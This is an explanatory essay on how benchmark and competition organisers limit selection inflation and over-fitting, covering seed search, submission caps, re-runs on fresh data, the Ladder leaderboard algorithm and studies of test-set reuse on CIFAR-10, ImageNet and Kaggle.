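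In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, entrants trained the best language model they could fit into 16 megabytes, in ten minutes on eight processors. According to the contest's FAQ on Mintlify, they could tune hyperparameters over a series of runs, but could not run thousands of seeds and submit the best without disclosing it, though there is "no perfectly clean line" between tuning and that kind of seed search. To claim a record, an entrant had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 in loss and show this at p < 0.01 over several independent runs.

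OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the organisers reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard. Running a program again with the same seed on the same machine can give the same lucky score, so an organiser has to change the seed to detect a lucky one.

### How AlgoPerf set its targets

A lucky run can also distort a benchmark before anyone submits an entry. AlgoPerf's organisers needed a target score for each workload. Tuning good optimizers and using the best score, the obvious method, would have made the target depend partly on the luck of the best trial.

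Dahl and colleagues ran 200 trials for each of four optimizers on each of the eight workloads. For each workload, they took the configuration with the best validation score of the 800 trials and trained it 20 more times with different seeds. The median of the 20 new validation scores became the validation target. Ten of the 20 runs reached it, and the worst test score among those ten became the test target.

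The table shows the results for the two image workloads and the two speech workloads, as error rates (lower is better).

| Workload | Best original trial | Median of 20 re-runs | Range of the re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.53% | 22.57% | 22.48–22.75% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 22.53% | 22.69% | 22.44–22.93% |
| Speech, Conformer | 7.78% | 7.85% | 7.62–10.43% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 11.40% | 11.62% | 11.34–17.15% |

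The median re-run was worse than the original trial on all eight workloads, though on some the difference was tiny. On the vision transformer and on DeepSpeech, only one re-run in 20 beat the original. If the organisers had used the original scores as targets, the same recipe would have missed the target on those two workloads 19 times out of 20.

The median also protects against unlucky runs. Two of the 20 DeepSpeech runs went badly wrong, which pulled the mean up to about 12.0%. The other 18 did better than that, so a target based on the mean would have been too easy.

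The re-runs were cheap compared with the search. They took 160 training runs for the eight workloads, against 6,400 trials before them.

### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its prediction error (the loss) on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 81 seconds in May 2026. Entrants cut training as short as they can, so record runs finish very close to the target. The loss varies by about 0.001 to 0.0015 from run to run.

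The rules changed as this became a problem. In November 2024, according to the copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, an entrant only had to reach a loss of 3.28. The organiser, Keller Jordan, advised aiming for 3.278, apparently after someone's run missed the target in an attempt to certify it. By February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants had to submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss was at or below 3.28.

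One standard way to test this uses the mean m and standard deviation s of n runs:

t = (3.28 − m) / (s / √n).

djdumpling's group made a small change to the model and cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. Ten runs had a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105, so t is about 4.1 and p about 0.0014, which passes. Cutting the steps without changing the model gave a mean of 3.28316, which fails.

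An earlier version of the group's change shows what the rule prevents. Its mean was 3.28155 with a standard deviation of 0.00086, so about one run in 28 would fall below 3.28 by luck. Under the 2024 rule, an entrant could have trained it a few dozen times and submitted only a log that passed.

The test doesn't measure whether the new model has a lower loss than the old one. djdumpling gives the same p-value for that claim, but the old code had a mean loss of 3.27941, and with ten runs each, a difference this small has a p-value of around 0.1. The new version did run 0.55 seconds faster, and run times varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so the speed-up is real.

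The rule also doesn't account for abandoned ideas. The group worked on about two dozen variants. If 24 variants each had a true mean exactly on the target, the chance that at least one would pass at p < 0.01 would be about 21%.

The late-2025 rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) exempted entrants from the statistical test if they only made the code run faster, without changing the learning. One record holder ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of 3.281, and that 22 and 25 very probably did too. The entrants hadn't meant to change the learning, and nobody had checked whether something else had changed it. Jordan traced the likely cause to a small change to number formats, which Jordan had made while re-timing record 21 and the later entrants had inherited. Jordan let the four records stand because the fault was probably not the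 entrants' and was easy to fix.

### Which submission counts

Competition entrants usually send in many submissions, so the organiser needs a rule for which one counts for the prize. Many organisers show scores on one part of the test data during the contest and withhold scores on another part until the end.

DrivenData, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, has picked the winning submission automatically. When the user wdong asked on its forum how this worked, the answer was that each entrant's best-performing submission would count, and that entrants could submit up to three times a day. wdong objected that people could then raise their chance of winning by submitting more entries, and asked for a fixed number of nominated entries to discourage them from resubmitting the same model with new seeds.

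In another thread, *How to pick which submission is used as the final one*, aiva00 wanted to choose a robust submission over one that had over-fitted the small public sample. aiva00 was told that the site would use the score on the prize-determining leaderboard, not the public one. Competitors therefore don't risk picking the wrong submission, but this doesn't answer wdong's objection. aiva00 gave the example of a task where noise in the data limits accuracy to 88% and the leading entries all reach 86% or 87%, so the winner might be whoever submitted most.

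In the earlier example of 1,000 test items, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.9 between scores, a team that sends three entries a day for 60 days can expect its best hidden score to be about 1.1 points too high, compared with about 0.5 for a team that sends five in total. The daily limit applies equally to both teams, but the busier one gains an advantage of 0.6 points. In wdong's competition, the visible part of the test data also counted towards the final ranking, so entrants could use feedback from it to guide their next entry.

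wdong instead wanted entrants to nominate a few submissions before seeing any hidden scores. Kaggle competitions usually allow two. If the better of two nominated entries counts, the expected inflation in this example is about 0.2 points, however many entries the team submitted. With only one nomination, the expected inflation is zero. The drawback is that a team may not nominate its best entry.

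OpenKBP, a 2020 contest on predicting radiation doses for cancer treatment, had a stricter rule. When siriwillems (2020), in *Evaluation Test Set*, asked the organisers how they would prevent over-fitting, they replied that each team could enter one model. A team could resubmit, but only its last submission would count, and nobody would see any test scores until the contest closed. Another entrant worried that a formatting mistake would go unnoticed and suggested publishing scores and capping submissions. The organisers promised to contact anyone whose file was invalid. They refused to publish scores because a team can learn something about the test data even from a rival's result, and teams could start using the test set as a validation set.

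## Re-running submissions on unseen data

OpenKBP's organisers protected their test set by withholding all scores on it until the contest closed. Most organisers want to give entrants feedback during the contest, but the scores become less reliable as entrants tune their submissions to them. Organisers can still get a ranking unaffected by this tuning if they re-run the frozen submissions on unseen data.

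### The order of the steps

1. Each entrant hands over the final code and settings, plus the trained network if the organiser won't retrain it. The organiser freezes all of it.
2. The organiser then draws the new data, or unseals it.
3. The organiser runs every submission once, on the organiser's own machines, without internet access.
4. The organiser ranks the entries by that run alone.

If the new data exist before submissions are frozen, somebody can leak them or tune on them. Each submission should run only once, because an organiser who repeats only the disappointing runs gives some entrants a second chance at a good score. Crashes are harder to handle, so the organiser should decide beforehand what penalty, if any, a crash carries.

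One contest on Synapse, a platform for biomedical data challenges, let teams repair programs that crashed without learning anything about their scores. On 2 March the organisers froze the leaderboard, released the data behind it and opened a separate queue for final entries. For two weeks each team could make one valid submission a day to that queue, and learned only whether the program had run. The last submission counted.

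Secret data no longer count as unseen once entrants can use scores on them to choose between submissions. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* (2026), entrants submitted code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly, and the platform ran it on recorded answers that the organisers have never released. For three months, the platform returned a result for every submission, so entrants could select on those results without seeing the answers. The final scoring pass, due after the deadline on 30 November, gives a ranking unaffected by this selection only if it uses answers that produced none of the earlier scores.

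### Four kinds of re-run

Suppose the new optimizer's network scored 95.4% on the visible test photographs and AdamW's scored 94.8%. The inventor ran 200 trials for the new optimizer and one for AdamW. Suppose also that 0.2 points of the 0.6-point lead come from luck with the test photographs, 0.2 from a lucky seed and 0.2 from better tuning, though nobody can see this split. The organiser will learn different things depending on which parts of the experiment change in the re-run.

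| Re-run | What stays frozen | What it can expose | Lead that remains, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same network on new examples | The trained network | Selection on noise in the visible test set | 0.4 points |
| Retrain with new seeds, score on new examples | Code and settings | A lucky run | 0.2 points |
| Retrain on a new dataset | Code and settings | Settings that suit only the old task | Could go either way |
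| Re-tune on a new task under the declared budget | Code, search space and number of trials | A method that needs more tuning than its inventor declared | None, if the two optimizers are equally good |

Scoring the same network on new examples takes the least compute because nobody trains anything. When Fregonara and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on newer photographs, the 0.12-point advantage disappeared. This kind of re-run can't expose a lucky seed, though, because a network from a lucky seed may really be better than networks from other seeds, in which case it also does better on new photographs. The luck only shows when somebody trains again and gets an ordinary network, as AlgoPerf's organisers did when they re-ran their best configurations to set targets. The organiser has to pick the new seeds and should average over several, since one new seed can be lucky too.

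Retraining on a new dataset with frozen settings is a harsh test, and a bad result is ambiguous. Dahl and colleagues found that even the best all-round AdamW setting was 19.5% worse than it needed to be on at least one workload. So an optimizer that fails on the new dataset may only need a different learning rate. The test is fair if the method's inventor claims that one setting works everywhere.

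Re-tuning each method on the new task reveals undeclared tuning effort, but it requires a full hyperparameter sweep per method. Suppose an optimizer's inventor used many undeclared trials to narrow its search space, so that half of the configurations in it work well on CIFAR-10. Five random trials then find a good one 97% of the time. If only 5% of the same space works well on a new task, five trials succeed 23% of the time, and the optimizer would need 68 trials to get back to 97%.

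### Why better tuning survives new photographs

The 0.2 points from tuning are a real advantage on CIFAR-10, because a well-chosen learning rate also helps the network classify new photographs of the same kind. Re-running a submission on such photographs removes only the part of the score that depended on the original ones.

Scoring a submitted network on unseen data should satisfy someone who wants to use it, because they care how well it works and not how many trials it took, but it would mislead someone choosing an optimizer. For example, most of the gap between Xin's two versions of Muon came from a shared weight decay that hurt one version more than the other, not from a lucky pick. Scoring the original networks on unseen text would probably have left the gap about the same.

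An organiser who can afford only to re-score therefore has to enforce equal tuning earlier, through the budget. The re-run can't repair it afterwards.

### AlgoPerf's held-out workloads

The first AlgoPerf competition had eight public workloads and six held-out ones. Each held-out workload was a public one with a small change to the network, such as a different activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input). Kasimbeg and colleagues explain that the organisers couldn't generate the held-out workloads until they had frozen the submissions. An entry earned no points on a held-out workload, but if it failed on one, it lost its score on the corresponding public workload.

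The organisers also gave external-tuning entries the full tuning procedure on the altered networks. The 3,850 runs they reported confirm this, since 11 entries (including the baseline) × 14 workloads × 25 runs gives that total. The entries were therefore re-tuned under the declared budget, but on tasks that differed only slightly from the public ones.

The rule cancelled 7 of the 88 scores on public workloads in the external-tuning contest (8%) and 2 of the 48 in the self-tuning contest (4%). According to the published times, in one of these nine cases an entry called CASPR Adaptive crashed on the altered translation workload. In the other eight, the entry reached the target on the altered network within the time limit but took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, which AlgoPerf counts as a failure.

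Five of those eight were on one workload, OGBG, which predicts properties of molecules. CASPR Adaptive finished the altered version in 12% of the time limit, so any entry that needed more than 48% failed, including the baseline, which needed 68%. It's hard to call this over-fitting to the public workload, since an entry could lose its score because one rival was extremely fast.

When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking without the held-out workloads, only AMOS and CASPR Adaptive, which had come seventh and eighth, swapped places. One reason the other entries kept their order is that the five that lost their OGBG scores were exactly those ranked second to sixth.

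The organisers then proposed dropping the held-out workloads. These accounted for six of every 14 scoring runs, and people had to design and build each one, partly after the deadline. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest adding one or two public workloads instead, such as a language model, and expect similar benefits with less computation.

That proposal makes sense as a way to save money, but the evidence that held-out tasks don't matter is weak. Entrants knew about them in advance, which Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged over-fitting. Nobody can measure that effect from the final scores. The alterations were also small, and teams can tune on extra public workloads beforehand.

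Scoring entries on only the benchmark's small "qualification set", meant as a first screen that takes less compute, could change the rankings substantially. Removing any single workload had much less effect and changed a winner in only one case.

### WhestBench's fresh networks

Unseen data are easy to produce when a computer can generate them. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) introduces a contest where this is possible, launched for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The contest, also called WhestBench, runs on AIcrowd, a site for machine-learning competitions.

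Each test item is a neural network with random weights. An entrant's program receives the weights and must estimate the average output of each unit over random inputs, using a limited amount of arithmetic. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results, but the Alignment Research Center hopes somebody will find a better one that works from the weights. The score is the squared error in the last layer, reduced by up to half for programs that use less arithmetic than allowed, so lower is better. The organisers can generate a new test network just by changing the random seed.

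During Phase 1, the platform ran every submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. The entrant marius_binner noticed a submission that used exactly the same amount of arithmetic on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and asked whether entrants could over-fit to the public 50. In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers answered that they used the private 50 to watch for this kind of divergence, and set out how they would award the prizes:

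- After the phase, each team selects up to two submissions. If it selects none, the organisers take its two best from the public leaderboard.
- The organisers generate a new set of networks from private seeds that they haven't used in either phase, with the same range of sizes and the same arithmetic budget.
- They choose the number of networks by statistical analysis, so that the test can separate close entries.
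- They re-run the selected submissions, and this re-run alone decides the prizes.

According to the AIcrowd challenge page, each team has one designated submission in Phase 2. If two teams finish very close together, the organisers generate more networks until the noise is small enough to separate them, and use other measures only if that fails. Few contests can generate more test data this way; an organiser with 1,000 labelled medical scans, for example, cannot simply produce another 1,000.

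The organisers also control the randomness. AIcrowd's *Pre-Submission Checklist* tells entrants to take random numbers from a seed that the grader supplies, and warns that they may lose a prize if they use their own seeds. This stops a team from climbing the public leaderboard by trying 500 seeds and keeping the one that scores best on the public networks, a gain that would not carry over to the fresh networks.

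Entrants adapted to the announced re-run. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help summarise the write-ups that teams had posted. One team, nitiz_khanal, built a "private-safe" program that stored no answers for the public networks and sampled little enough to stay within the budget even on an unusually demanding network. Another entrant, kaileh57, tuned the threshold below which a program ignores weakly active units. Thresholds between 0.022 and 0.025 looked better than 0.020 during development but did worse on 24 fresh networks, so kaileh57 kept 0.020. In effect, kaileh57 ran the organisers' test privately before submitting, which any entrant can do when new test networks can be generated at will.

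kaileh57 also pointed out that AIcrowd doesn't publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the file it grades, so an entrant can't prove that a saved copy is the graded one. Publishing the hash at the freeze would cost nothing and would protect both sides.

Re-running a program on new networks won't catch it if it gets around the arithmetic counter, because it will do the same on those networks. Before the Phase 1 re-run, the organisers removed the top two entries on the public leaderboard, whose scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ were far below the roughly 9 × 10⁻⁸ of the best documented methods. jamesrahenry found no published technique that could explain the scores and no public explanation for the removal. For Phase 2, the organisers banned all computation outside the counter and added automated checks, with a person reviewing doubtful cases (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation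 Challenge is live*).

Entrants kept reporting faults in the counter during Phase 2. The organisers said they would fix it and re-evaluate the affected submissions before teams selected their final ones. Otherwise, teams would be choosing by scores that might change in the final re-run.

The re-run also tests each program only on the kind of network the organisers specified. Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods were mostly versions of sampling. For Phase 2 the organisers switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make a rival family of methods more competitive. The Phase 1 ranking may hold for deep, narrow networks but be a poor guide to wide ones.

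### The visible 60% in an Alzheimer's contest

The ADDI Alzheimer's Detection Challenge, also on AIcrowd, began with nearly the opposite rules. The test set had 1,473 samples, and the public leaderboard showed scores on 60% of them. AIcrowd staff said in *Submission rules* that the final ranking would use all the samples and count each team's best-scoring submission. The platform ran only the prediction part of each entry, without retraining the model.

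One entrant complained on the forum that the rules rewarded fine-tuning to the public leaderboard and submitting many varied models, since each submission was "basically a lottery ticket" and only one of 200 had to get lucky. Another added a third method, changing individual predictions by hand and watching how the score moved.

If a team uses any of these tricks to gain 5 points on the visible samples and none on the hidden ones, its final score rises by about 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, but it would gain nothing under a ranking that uses only hidden samples.

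ADDI, the sponsor, first responded by threatening to disqualify anyone who engaged in "leaderboard probing". The entrant tymur_prorochenko asked for a definition, saying that most participants had submitted all zeros and all ones to learn how common each diagnosis was, and that adjusting a model after seeing its public score was also probing. Another entrant thought the distinction was obvious and that probing meant working out the true labels of particular rows. tymur_prorochenko argued more broadly that organisers should design contests to prevent the leak instead of forbidding people to use it.

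AIcrowd then announced that the final ranking would use only the hidden 40%, roughly 590 samples. This removed the reward for probing, but a team that made many submissions could still rank highly because one of them scored well by chance. Limiting each team to one or two nominated submissions, as wdong wanted DrivenData to do, would have addressed that too.

### Submission caps

When nobody can generate new test data, organisers have to limit the feedback teams get. The simplest way is to cap submissions. WhestBench cut its cap from 50 per team per day in Phase 1 to 10 in Phase 2.

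The majority-vote attack on coin-flip answers illustrates how a cap on submissions limits score inflation. With k random answer sheets, the attacker can expect a visible score of about Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)) on n questions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, but the true accuracy stays at 50%.

| Cap over 60 days | Submissions | Visible score, 4,000 questions | Visible score, 40,000 questions |
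|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 180 | 57% | 52% |
| 10 a day | 600 | 62% | 54% |
| 50 a day | 3,000 | 76% | 59% |

These are worst cases, but the table shows that a cap of 10 submissions a day can be strict for one test set and loose for another. 180 submissions to a 4,000-question test set leak more than 600 submissions to a 40,000-question one.

A limit on attempts also has to be the same for every team. In AIcrowd's *Final Results & Next Steps*, an entrant in another contest complained that some teams had 20 attempts in the last phase and others 30, apparently because of time zones. If entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of 30 beats the best of 20 by about 0.18 standard deviations on average. That advantage is tiny, but the entrant said the gaps between teams were tiny too.

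### Public and private portions

An organiser who splits the test set into a public portion for the leaderboard and a private portion for the final ranking has to balance their sizes. A small public portion gives entrants noisy feedback, and a small private portion makes the final ranking noisy.

Some organisers also hide how they split the test data. When a competitor asked DrivenData what share was public in one of its contests, the staff declined to say and urged people to build models that generalise well. Keeping the share secret probably adds little protection, because the majority-vote attack works without knowing which questions count towards the public score.

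ARC Prize, which runs contests on abstract puzzles and is unconnected with the Alignment Research Center, keeps a third portion of its puzzles. Its main contest uses a fully private set. Its secondary leaderboard allows commercial models that need the internet, so the puzzles have to leave the organisers' machines. That leaderboard uses a separate "semi-private" set of 100 tasks, so a leak there would not expose the fully private set.

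### The Ladder, step by step

An organiser can also limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the observation that a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for each team's best one so far. Their algorithm keeps one number per team, the best error it has shown that team, and uses a fixed step size η:

1. Compute the new submission's error on the public test data.
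2. If it is lower than the team's displayed error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
3. Otherwise, display the old number again.

Here is an invented team's progress with a step of one percentage point.

| Submission | Measured error | Must be below | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | (no limit yet) | 24% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 23% | 23% |
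| 4 | 22.2% | 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 22% | 22% |

After submission 2, the team knows only that its score hasn't improved by a full point. Submission 2 might be slightly better than the first or much worse. An ordinary leaderboard would have shown 23.6%, and the team could have started tuning for differences of a few tenths of a point, many of them noise.

The proof counts how many different histories a team could possibly see. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the displayed number can fall at most about 1/η times, and a history consists of the moments when it fell and the values it fell to. Blum and Hardt show that, for t submissions, this takes at most

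B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits.

With η = 0.01, B is about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and only about 2,600 for 100,000. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 test examples can reveal up to 12 bits per submission, or 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions and 1.2 million for 100,000. The team's choices can depend only on what it saw, so there are at most 2^B situations to guard against, and the usual statistical guarantee for a list of pre-planned tests applies to all of them at once.

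With the best choice of η, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can push it up to the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can do better than about √(log k / n), even if entrants fix all their submissions in advance.

The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak at ordinary test-set sizes, however. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, the formula allows an error of about 22 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Even with a million examples, it allows 3.5 points. The case for using the Ladder rests more on how it performed in tests.

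### Testing the Ladder

Blum and Hardt tested a version that doesn't need the organiser to set a step size. It compares the new submission with the team's previous best, example by example, and calculates the standard deviation s of the differences. It displays the new error only if the improvement exceeds one standard error, s/√n, so smaller improvements are enough when the two submissions are more alike. With n = 4,000 examples, the required improvement is about 0.35 percentage points if the two classifiers differ in correctness on 5% of the examples, and about 0.7 if they differ on 20%.

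They attacked this version with random answer sheets, using 4,000 coin-flip labels for the public score and 8,000 more as an independent check. The ordinary leaderboard, which released every score to five decimal places, became badly biased as the number of submissions grew. With the Ladder, the attacker can use only the sheets that set a new record. A random sequence of 1,000 scores sets only seven or eight records, even without a required margin. The Ladder's bias was no larger than the luckiest random sheet would show, about 2.6 points for 1,000 sheets.

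Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's final rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and three neighbouring places changed on the public one. Those differences were within the noise. When they compared the leading public submission with the other nine on the private data, only two differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests.

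That contest had little over-fitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does honest entrants little harm, but it doesn't show that they needed it. Blum and Hardt suggest that they may not need it, because someone who looks at the test score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is already doing what the Ladder does. This fits the finding that Kaggle entrants rarely over-fit much despite constant resubmission.

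The replay couldn't measure how people would behave if they received less feedback. Blum and Hardt hoped less feedback might encourage better submissions, and suggested trying the Ladder in a live contest. The likely drawback is that entrants who make small, genuine improvements would see no change in their score until the improvements add up to a full step, so they would need a good validation set of their own.

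*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the Ladder algorithm, which improves the worst-case error bound from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test examples. With ten times as many test examples, the old bound shrinks by a factor of 2.2 and the new one by 2.5. According to the paper, the same approach covers tuning and early stopping, where a researcher needs to find the best model but doesn't need accurate scores for the rest.

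The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so a person with ten accounts can combine the information from ten records. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, apart from logarithmic factors, and halving the error takes eight times as many examples. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts give no advantage. Most organisers forbid multiple accounts. The Stanford contest required every team to register its members by email, with names and affiliations, and allowed each person to join only one team.

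## Reading the difference between the visible score and the re-run

Scores on new data often come out lower than the scores entrants saw during the contest. Selection inflation is one possible cause, but the new data may also be harder than the old, and every test set involves some luck. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the fall as a sum:

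S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′).

S is the score on the visible test set, and S′ is the score on the new one. D and D′ are the accuracies the same network would have on unlimited data of the same kind as the visible set and the new set, respectively.

- S − D is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which the visible score is too high. Selection on the visible set raises it.
- D − D′ is the *distribution gap*, which is positive if the new kind of data is harder for this network.
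- D′ − S′ is sampling noise in the new set.

An organiser can measure only S and S′, so one fall doesn't reveal which part caused it.

### What a single entry can prove

In the earlier example with 1,000 test items and 80% accuracy, picking the best of 20 similar trials inflated the score by about 0.75 points. Each score has a standard error of 1.26 points, so the difference between one network's scores on two independent sets has a standard error of

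√(1.26² + 1.26²) ≈ 1.8 points.

A fall of 0.75 points is less than half of that. Even a network that nobody selected for its visible score would fall by at least 0.75 points about a third of the time.

Larger test sets don't make selection inflation easier to detect, because the inflation and the standard error both shrink with the square root of the number of items. With 100,000 items in each set, the inflation from the same search would still be about 0.4 standard errors. The organiser would need about 23 such searches, each with its own pair of test sets, before the average fall reached two of its own standard errors. This is why the good evidence about over-fitting comes from studies of many models or many contests.

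### Comparing gains instead of scores

The organiser can remove much of the uncertainty by scoring a baseline, such as the AdamW network, on both sets. If the new photographs are blurrier, both networks lose accuracy, but the gap between them changes much less than either score. Testing both networks on the same photographs also cancels out luck that affects both.

To get the standard error of the lead, give each item +1 if only the new optimizer's network is right, −1 if only the AdamW network is right, and 0 otherwise. The lead g is the average of these numbers over n items. If exactly one network is right on a share d of the items, the standard error is

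√((d − g²) / n),

and g² is usually small enough to ignore. The table gives the result in percentage points for two networks that are each about 80% accurate.

| Share of items on which exactly one is right | 1,000 new items | 10,000 new items |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (errors correlated at 0.9) | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 32% (unrelated errors) | 1.8 | 0.57 |

Testing the lead requires only the photographs that exactly one of the two networks gets right. If there are 100 of these among 1,000 photographs, and the new optimizer's network is right on 60 of them, its lead is 2 points. That is (60 − 40)/√100 = 2 standard errors, which is borderline at the usual 5% threshold. A half-point lead would need about 16,000 photographs to reach 2 standard errors, assuming the networks differed on the same share of them.

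Suppose the new optimizer led by 2.0 points on the visible 1,000 photographs and leads by 1.2 on 1,000 new ones. The change in the lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of 0.8 is too small to show whether there was over-fitting. The judge doesn't need to settle that question to estimate the gain. Nobody used the new photographs to make any choices, so 1.2 is an unbiased estimate of the gain on data of that kind. The judge should use 1.2, give or take 1.0, and ignore the 2.0, because averaging the two leads would keep half of any inflation from selection.

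This guarantee covers an entry that the judge chose before the re-run. If the organiser re-runs 20 entries and picks the best, the winner's re-run score is again the best of 20 noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high. The contest is still fair, because every entry had the same chance of good luck.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

By 2019, researchers had been reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the collection the originals came from, matched the keywords within each category, and had two graduate students follow the original labelling instructions. Fregonara and colleagues' 0.12-point advantage later disappeared on this set, called CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, Recht's team took 10,000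 Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" scored a wide range of published networks on new test sets, mostly using weights or code that other people had released. Every network did worse than on the original test sets, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-five accuracy, which measures how often the right answer is among the network's top five guesses, fell by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

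The ranking of the networks hardly changed in the re-run. On CIFAR-10, the top network stayed first, and the networks that had ranked 27th, 30th and 31st kept their places. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third and the fourth-placed network rose to first. But those two had been only 0.4 points apart on the original test, and both scored 72.2% on the new photographs.

A straight line fits the scores well:

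- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If years of tuning on the old test set had produced fake progress, the later and more heavily tuned networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

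### How harder images can explain the falls

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which harder images produce this pattern without any over-fitting. Each image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve, and each network has a skill. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a constant amount and equally varied, then for every network

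Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − c,

with the same c throughout. Setting c to 0.45 comes close to the measured CIFAR-10 scores.

| Network | Original accuracy | New accuracy, measured | New accuracy, with c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Small older convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
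| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The best network lost 2.9 points and the worst lost 12.5, but in Recht and colleagues' model the same increase in difficulty accounts for both drops. They offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation. Someone who saw only the raw drops might conclude that the weaker entry had over-fitted. Harder data can also widen a real lead. The Wide ResNet was 2.4 points ahead of ResNet-110 on the old images and 4.5 ahead on the new ones, and a widening like that could hide some selection inflation. Entries are therefore best compared with baselines of similar accuracy.

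"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives evidence that small choices in building a test set matter a lot. It measures how often workers picked each photograph as an example of its category, and builds three test sets from the same pool. In all three, the labels were correct and workers had picked the images more than 70% of the time on average.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each image | Change in average accuracy |
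|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' pick rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. But that choice doesn't fully explain the 11.8-point fall. Workers had picked the original images only 71% of the time, no more often than the new ones, so by this measure the new images were no harder.

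The study also can't rule out that test-set reuse inflated every score by about the same amount, a form of over-fitting that would leave the order and the slope intact. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that testing for it probably requires new images drawn at random from exactly the same pool as the old ones.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle shuffles a contest's test items together before dividing them into public and private parts. When the split is truly random, the distribution gap is zero, and only selection and noise can make the public and private scores differ.

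In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, private scores rose in step with public scores. The exception, a contest on detecting surface types with a robot, had a non-random split.

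Over-fitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so they also looked at the top 10% separately. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, these entries' public scores were about a percentage point higher than their private ones. With an accuracy of about 55% and some 200,000 test items, chance would typically produce a gap of only 0.24 points, so it probably doesn't explain this one. In a contest on recognising spoken words, the private scores were about a point higher than the public ones.

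They then calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Small probabilities were more common than chance would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. They were least common among teams' first submissions, which were made without feedback. This pattern fits mild over-fitting. But the calculation assumes each submission had its own random split, whereas all entries in a contest share one, and many use the same standard software.

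Averaged over all of a contest's submissions, the gap was usually within 2 points, positive or negative. Five contests had larger gaps: the robot contest, three with a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and one with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation needs broader evidence.

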